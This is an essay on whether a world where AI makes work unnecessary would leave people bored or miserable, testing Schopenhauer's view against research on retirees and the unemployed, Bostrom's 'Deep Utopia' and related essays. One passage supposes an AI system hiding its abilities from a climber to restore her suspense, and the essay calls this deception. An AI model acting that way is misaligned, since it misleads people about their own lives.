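Retirees have entire days free, and in large American surveys over 90% of them are satisfied with their lives (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026, *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*). To learn how people might fare if AI made paid work unnecessary, Chan and colleagues, who work at the AI company Google DeepMind, reviewed research on people who do not work or do not need to. One study that followed people through retirement found little change in wellbeing for about 70% of them. About 25% felt worse at first and then recovered, and about 5%, often people with stressful jobs, steadily improved. The study identified no group whose wellbeing fell permanently.

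These results count against Schopenhauer's claim that a life without pressing wants leads to boredom. They probably make retirement look somewhat better than it is, because the study of the transition included only people who lived for at least eight years or so after retiring, which left out anyone who declined quickly and died. Retirement also causes some loss of memory and other mental abilities, which can happen even to retirees who are satisfied with life. On average it causes a small loss of purpose too, although people leaving exhausting jobs with little freedom often gain purpose.

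Between 20 and 30% of retirees say they had no real choice about retiring, because of bad health, a lost job or a relative who needed care. Chan and colleagues report that these people do considerably worse than those who chose to retire, even when researchers adjust for health and income. Their wellbeing falls much as it does among the unemployed. Both groups of retirees have stopped working and have the same free time to fill, so if idleness itself made people wretched, it should do so whether or not they chose it.

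The unemployed are the group closest to Schopenhauer's picture of misery without work, but boredom does not seem to be the main cause of their trouble. Losing a job lowers life satisfaction and damages mental health, and the harm is not only self-reported. After plant closures in Denmark, which has a generous welfare system, the death rate among workers who lost their jobs was 79% higher in the first year and still 11% higher twenty years later. Yet some research finds that unemployed people feel about as good from moment to moment as people with jobs. Many people do not enjoy working, and the unemployed spend more of the day on leisure. Boredom is a feeling, so if it were what harmed the unemployed, they should feel worse from moment to moment than people with jobs.

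A German study found that unemployed people became significantly more satisfied with their lives when they reached pension age and began to call themselves retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. Their days were just as empty, but nobody expected them to have a job any more. Relief from shame therefore seems to explain the improvement much better than relief from boredom.

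Lottery winners are more like Schopenhauer's idle rich, but in the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, 85 to 89% of them kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, which is not enough for a young person to retire on. But in one of the American studies, the people who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Many of the Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours.

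Schopenhauer could say that the winners kept working because they expected to be bored at home. Nietzsche's view that people want challenging activity explains their choice equally well, and some may have kept working out of habit. Those with rewarding jobs were more likely to stay, which suggests that they liked the work, but this also fits Schopenhauer's explanation, since a dull job would do little to relieve boredom. People who keep working after winning millions cannot show what happens to those who stop. Chan and colleagues do not cover people who inherit great wealth, and they leave the movement of people who save hard to retire young for later research. These groups are the most like the restless travellers in Schopenhauer's essays.

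### A world that still needs effort

All of these people live in societies where most adults have to work, which may make life without work look worse or better than it would be in a land of plenty. It may look worse because the unemployed compare themselves with people who have jobs. In a British study, unemployment did less harm to people if their partner or many of their neighbours were also out of work. If nobody had to work, there would be little reason to be ashamed of not working.

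Retirement may look better because retirees can still be useful. Chan and colleagues report that volunteering for even an hour or two a week improves older people's health and sense of purpose, and that the benefits are greater when the volunteers feel appreciated. The citizens of the Gulf states offer a partial comparison, since many of them held secure, well-paid government jobs with light duties before the oil price fell in 2014. Public employees in Arab countries reported being happier than private ones, so people can apparently be content with rather little work, though good pay may account for much of this. But psychologists have not been able to study people whose help nobody needs. Even an easy government job may serve somebody, and a retired man who drives his neighbour to hospital knows that she would otherwise have trouble getting there.

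## Imagined futures of AI abundance

In an essay that Essay Daily (2017) dates to 1899, the American philosopher and psychologist William James described a visit to Chautauqua, a comfortable model community beside a lake. *Beware the Too-Perfect Life* quotes him as saying that the town could satisfy every necessary want and most of the superfluous ones. In an extract in The Sun Magazine, he says that he went for a day, stayed for a week, and on leaving caught himself saying "Ouf! What a relief!" His longer stay suggests that he was not bored there. He complained that the place was tame, which could be true even if everyone living there was happy.

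In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes worried about what people would do once they had solved the economic problem. Nick Bostrom says in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024) that Keynes expected people to be four to eight times richer within a century and to hardly need to work. Bostrom reckons that people now work perhaps a quarter less and have mostly used their higher productivity to buy more, often to outdo their neighbours. But they could earn more only because employers needed their work. If AI systems did every job better and more cheaply, people might still want more but have no way to earn it.

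### Plenty for people as they are

If AI systems provided everyone with food, housing, medicine and whatever else a factory or clinic can supply, but human minds stayed as they are, some wants would still go unmet. Bostrom points out that if two billionaires both want the largest yacht in the world, no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. People would still fall in love with people who do not love them, and envy those who are luckier. AI companions may become very good company, but someone in love with a particular neighbour is unlikely to accept one as a substitute.

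Schopenhauer would say that the wants that remain amid abundance keep people in pain, and a utopian could answer that they keep people from being bored. Both could be right. Much depends on whether people can do anything about what they want. The owner of the smaller yacht cannot work overtime to buy a bigger one, but the man who loves his neighbour can learn to cook or to listen. In such a world, people would probably spend much of their effort on one another, because effort would still make a difference in their relationships.

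In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (2026), Clara Collier uses the courtiers of Versailles as an example of people who already lived in abundance without working for pay. They got land and positions through their connections. They had plays, operas and week-long feasts, but went to the theatre mainly to see who else was there and which faction their clothes showed they supported. The memoirist duc de Saint-Simon spent much of his life litigating matters such as whether magistrates could wear certain headgear in front of dukes. "His dignity was immense and constantly outraged", Collier writes. This fits Schopenhauer's view well, since Saint-Simon's desire for rank kept him from boredom by keeping him miserable. But Saint-Simon was an unusually disappointed man, and he was born into centuries-old feudal institutions that a rich future society need not revive.

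Collier's second case fits Schopenhauer less well. In 1984 the sociologist Susan Ostrander published a study of upper-class women in a Midwestern city, only one of whom had a job. They spent most of their time raising money for operas, hospitals and charities. About a third disliked this work and did it because their circle expected it. Several doubted that it achieved much, and one said, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying." Yet most enjoyed their lives, which Collier calls small but not bad. If Collier is right, these women were neither in much pain nor very bored, although Schopenhauer's dilemma implies they should have been one or the other.

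Wealthy wives who did charity work are an imperfect preview of post-scarcity life. Their husbands had jobs, and the hospitals they supported presumably needed the money. They also valued the work partly because it set them apart from people of lower status, and wealth could not set anyone apart if everyone had it.

Collier herself worries about conformity. In the late 1950s, working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End cared little about their jobs and spent their evenings talking with relatives and childhood friends. Their social life was warm, but they mercilessly bullied boys who did too well at school. Collier concludes that people can live without work but not without the respect of their peers. Work lets them earn that respect by what they do. She fears that without work they will get it from belonging to a group and will police who belongs.

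The anthropologist Claudia Strauss studied people returning to their jobs after the COVID-19 lockdowns and found that most were overwhelmingly relieved. She also reports some boredom among them. One woman, furloughed for months from a visitor centre, said she had nothing left to do after finishing all the projects in her house. The lockdowns had also closed most of the places where she might have gone instead, so her experience tells us little about a rich society where such places are open. Still, it suggests that many people would not find enough to do at home.

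### When minds can change too

Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a fairly superficial problem. He thinks a society could deal with it by teaching people to enjoy conversation, nature, sport and the arts in their leisure. He is more concerned with the deep utopia of his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), a world in which even hobbies lose their practical use. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, gives two of Bostrom's examples. Tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, and AI-directed brain editing could give people new knowledge without study. A retiree who now swims and takes Italian lessons would no longer need either to get fit or to learn Italian.

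Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from having a boring life. Boredom is a state of mind, whereas a life is boring because of what it contains, such as a lot of repetition. His example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*, who alters his mind so that he delights in carving table legs. Peer has carved hundreds of thousands of them without being bored, but his life is extremely boring. Bostrom thinks people who could alter their own minds could eliminate boredom in the same way. They would still have to decide whether they objected to living like Peer.

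Schopenhauer counted boredom as a form of suffering, so he must have meant the feeling of boredom, which Peer does not have. If everyone could be like Peer in this respect, critics could still complain that life in utopia was boring, but that would be James's complaint about Chautauqua, not Schopenhauer's about suffering.

Bostrom doubts that life in utopia would have to be as monotonous as Peer's. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he compares it to "a living kaleidoscope", in which fixed rules keep producing new patterns. He also thinks some pleasures survive repetition. Someone who has drunk more than 160,000 cups of tea may enjoy one on her 200th birthday as much as one she drank a century earlier. Schopenhauer could reply that she enjoys each cup only because she is thirsty again. Even if that is true, a thirst that can be quenched in minutes is a weak objection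 to utopia.

### Five defences against purposelessness

If nobody needs to do anything, people may feel their lives have no purpose. The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against this, and he goes through them on Clearer Thinking.

He begins with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. It may be the most important of the five. If engineers could produce lasting pleasure in someone who had lacked nothing beforehand, they would refute Schopenhauer's claim that happiness is negative, because the pleasure would not relieve any want.

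He adds to pleasure what he calls experience texture, meaning that people would enjoy something worth attending to, such as beauty, truth or goodness. Schopenhauer should find this attractive, since contemplating beauty was one of his two ways to escape pain and boredom. People with altered minds might be able to do it more easily and for longer.

The third defence is activity that is valuable in itself. People dance because they like dancing, and a machine that danced better would not give them a reason to stop.

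The fourth is artificial purpose. A golfer adopts the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into 18 holes with a club. Carrying the ball to each hole would be quicker but would not achieve her goal, because using the club is part of it. In the same way, utopians could set themselves goals that rule out asking an AI system for help.

Astral Codex Ten doubts that sport would survive so easily. Part of the excitement of weightlifting is that nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and regimen exactly how much she would lift next year, the winner might be whoever missed no training sessions. This is a good objection for record-breaking, but a much weaker one for playing for fun. Most people who play tennis on Sundays know that they will never win Wimbledon, and many could predict which of their friends will beat them.

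Bostrom's last defence is sociocultural entanglement, the idea that people can need things from one another that no machine can supply. If a bride wants her brother to write a speech for her wedding, he cannot satisfy her by having an AI write a better one. Traditions can work the same way, since a family has not really kept up a ritual if robots perform it. Bostrom also suggests that people could deliberately give their friends purposes by wanting them to do things. Astral Codex Ten's review describes a version in which one person arranges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and understandably criticises it as gimmicky.

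The wedding speech is the better example, because the bride did not start wanting it in order to keep her brother busy. It also suggests what could remain for a man who used to work to feed his children. He cannot decide to be needed as a breadwinner again, but his children may still want him, rather than a charming substitute, at their school play. Being wanted in this way may also reduce people's freedom, as it did for Collier's courtiers and West Enders, who were thoroughly entangled with one another.

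Hammerton thinks Bostrom has not shown that these goods make up for a loss of meaning, because Bostrom never explains how to weigh them against that loss. This is a fair criticism of a claim about the overall value of life in utopia. But Schopenhauer's objection is about suffering, so the five defences only have to keep people from being miserable to answer it.

### Choosing how long to wait

Schopenhauer conceded that life goes best when satisfaction follows a wish neither too quickly nor too slowly. An AI system that knew someone well could presumably manage this interval better than if it were left to luck, much as good teachers and game designers already do. It might suggest a slightly harder mountain to a climber each year, or let a novelist struggle with a chapter for a week before offering advice.

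Nobody would want such a system to delay everything. A patient, for example, would not want it to withhold a cancer drug until she had longed for it enough. The system would have to limit delays to things people can do without, but people would then know that the wait was artificial, like a lottery winner who puts his money in a drawer and pretends to save. A climber would know that the system could put her on the summit immediately. Hiding this from her could restore her suspense, but it would deceive her about her own life.

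Bostrom also briefly mentions the possibility of zones where utopia's rescuers do not operate, so a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if she regrets her choice and calls for help. If rescuers come, the danger was never quite real, but if they don't, people in utopia will die when they could easily be saved.

Most pursuits do not need such high stakes. People care intensely about chess games and choir concerts although nobody dies if they go badly, and they mostly accept the rules without anyone hiding the alternatives. Well-paced challenges would answer much of the weak form of Schopenhauer's objection, which concerns human beings as they are now. Schopenhauer would still call such a life tolerable at best, but that judgment depends on his view that happiness is only relief from pain or want.

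### How much boredom to keep

Some people who could get rid of boredom might prefer to keep it. In an essay on boredom, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky ranks it with sympathy and consciousness among the most important human qualities. He imagines aliens who never tire of anything and spend the whole history of their civilisation playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game. They enjoy themselves immensely, but he thinks their life lacks most of what makes a future worth wanting. He accepts that people can go on breathing and thinking in the same way for ever, but between these extremes he wants them to keep meeting things they can learn from.

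*Utopic Nightmares*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view. It holds that boredom was useful while people still had discoveries to make, but that a sufficiently advanced society could edit it out or let people choose when to feel it. It also follows the idea of perfecting people to an uncomfortable conclusion, a society of identical individuals who all have the best genes and upbringing.

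A reply on the same forum, *Against Against Boredom*, sides with Yudkowsky and uses a simple model of an agent to explain why. Let V(t) be the number of future states the agent can still reach at time t, or roughly how many options it has. A dead agent has none. The agent feels a reward R(t) that depends on whether its options have grown or shrunk, plus a constant c:

R(t) = V(t) − V(t − 1) + c

The constant c determines how the agent feels when nothing changes, and so whether it gets bored. If c is −2, gaining three options feels like +1, losing three feels like −5, and no change feels like −2, which is boredom. If c is +5, the same three outcomes feel like +8, +2 and +5. The agent still prefers gains to losses, but it enjoys all three.

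The model reproduces Schopenhauer's picture surprisingly well. Over a long life the gains and losses mostly cancel, so the total reward is the final number of options, minus the initial number, plus c for every step. An agent that starts with no options, ends with 100 and lives for 1,000 steps with c at −2 has a total of −1,900, or −1.9 per step. Unless its options can grow without limit, its average reward gets closer to c the longer it lives. Abundance raises its reward only while its options are growing, and the reward then returns to c. The model is a pure form of set-point theory, and the evidence that people do not adapt to everything counts against both.

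*Against Against Boredom* holds that the constant c is strongly negative in humans, since people suffer greatly from boredom. But most people in the surveys report being fairly happy and seldom bored, which suggests otherwise. If c means anything for humans, it is probably somewhat above zero for most of them.

The post also suggests why evolution might have made the constant c negative. In simulated annealing, a search method, a program deliberately makes some bad moves so that it does not get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best. Boredom might keep people from getting stuck in the same way. But a negative constant cannot do this by itself, because it lowers the reward for every action equally and so leaves the agent's ranking of them unchanged. The agent also needs a rule such as "try something new whenever the reward is below zero". Engineers who raised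 c could change that rule too, so that the agent tried something new whenever its reward fell below its usual level. It would then explore as much as before without suffering.

This also helps with Yudkowsky's aliens. A person could still strongly prefer new music to old, but feel the difference as a drop from delight to mild pleasure. She would change the record for the same reason people do now, without having to be miserable first.

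The post's main objection is that raising c improves how the agent feels without changing its actual situation, V. This is true in the model, and it is a reason not to make people blissful while they are in danger. But V counts only options. A man who hates every minute he spends in an enormous library has many options, yet few people would say he was doing well.

### Has the will stopped?

Most of this debate does not mention Schopenhauer. Collier, Yudkowsky and the two LessWrong posts discuss boredom or idleness without referring to him. The contents list of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* has a heading for Nietzsche but none for Schopenhauer, although Bostrom has recalled that a book of German philosophy he borrowed as a schoolboy probably included Schopenhauer. We therefore have to infer what Schopenhauer would have said about engineered minds from his own premises.

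Schopenhauer could say that a being with neither want nor boredom has stopped willing. If so, deep utopia has made people happy by altering them so that wanting no longer troubles them, which is much closer to the saint's denial of the will than to giving people what they want. Abundance would not explain their happiness, because the same alteration would make them equally content in a hut. On this view, Bostrom's utopians have conceded the objection, because they gave up on satisfying desire and changed themselves instead.

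This is a strong reply to a utopia of people lying in bliss and wanting nothing, but it does not fit the golfer, who badly wants to sink her putt, or the brother working on his wedding speech. Unlike the saint, they still have desires. In the model, their constant is high enough that a missed putt still feels good, though less good than a successful one.

Schopenhauer would answer that a want which does not hurt is not a want, since all willing begins in a painful lack. The example of the marathon runner casts doubt on this premise. People in deep utopia could also test it by removing the hurt and seeing whether they still got up in the morning to play golf. However, engineers could damage motivation by accident and leave the golfer like the rats without dopamine, able to enjoy a good putt but not moved to attempt one.

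Schopenhauer would be right that abundance alone does not guarantee contentment, and that some people might need a change in outlook more than in circumstances. But if he insisted that the golfer had denied the will, he would have to admit that technology could give everyone the escape from suffering that he thought only a few saints achieved, which would make his view a poor basis for opposing utopia.

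People might still refuse some alterations. The runner, for example, would probably refuse the pill that removed her wish to run. She would have much less reason to refuse one that only made mile twenty hurt less, though she might ask to keep some of the pain.
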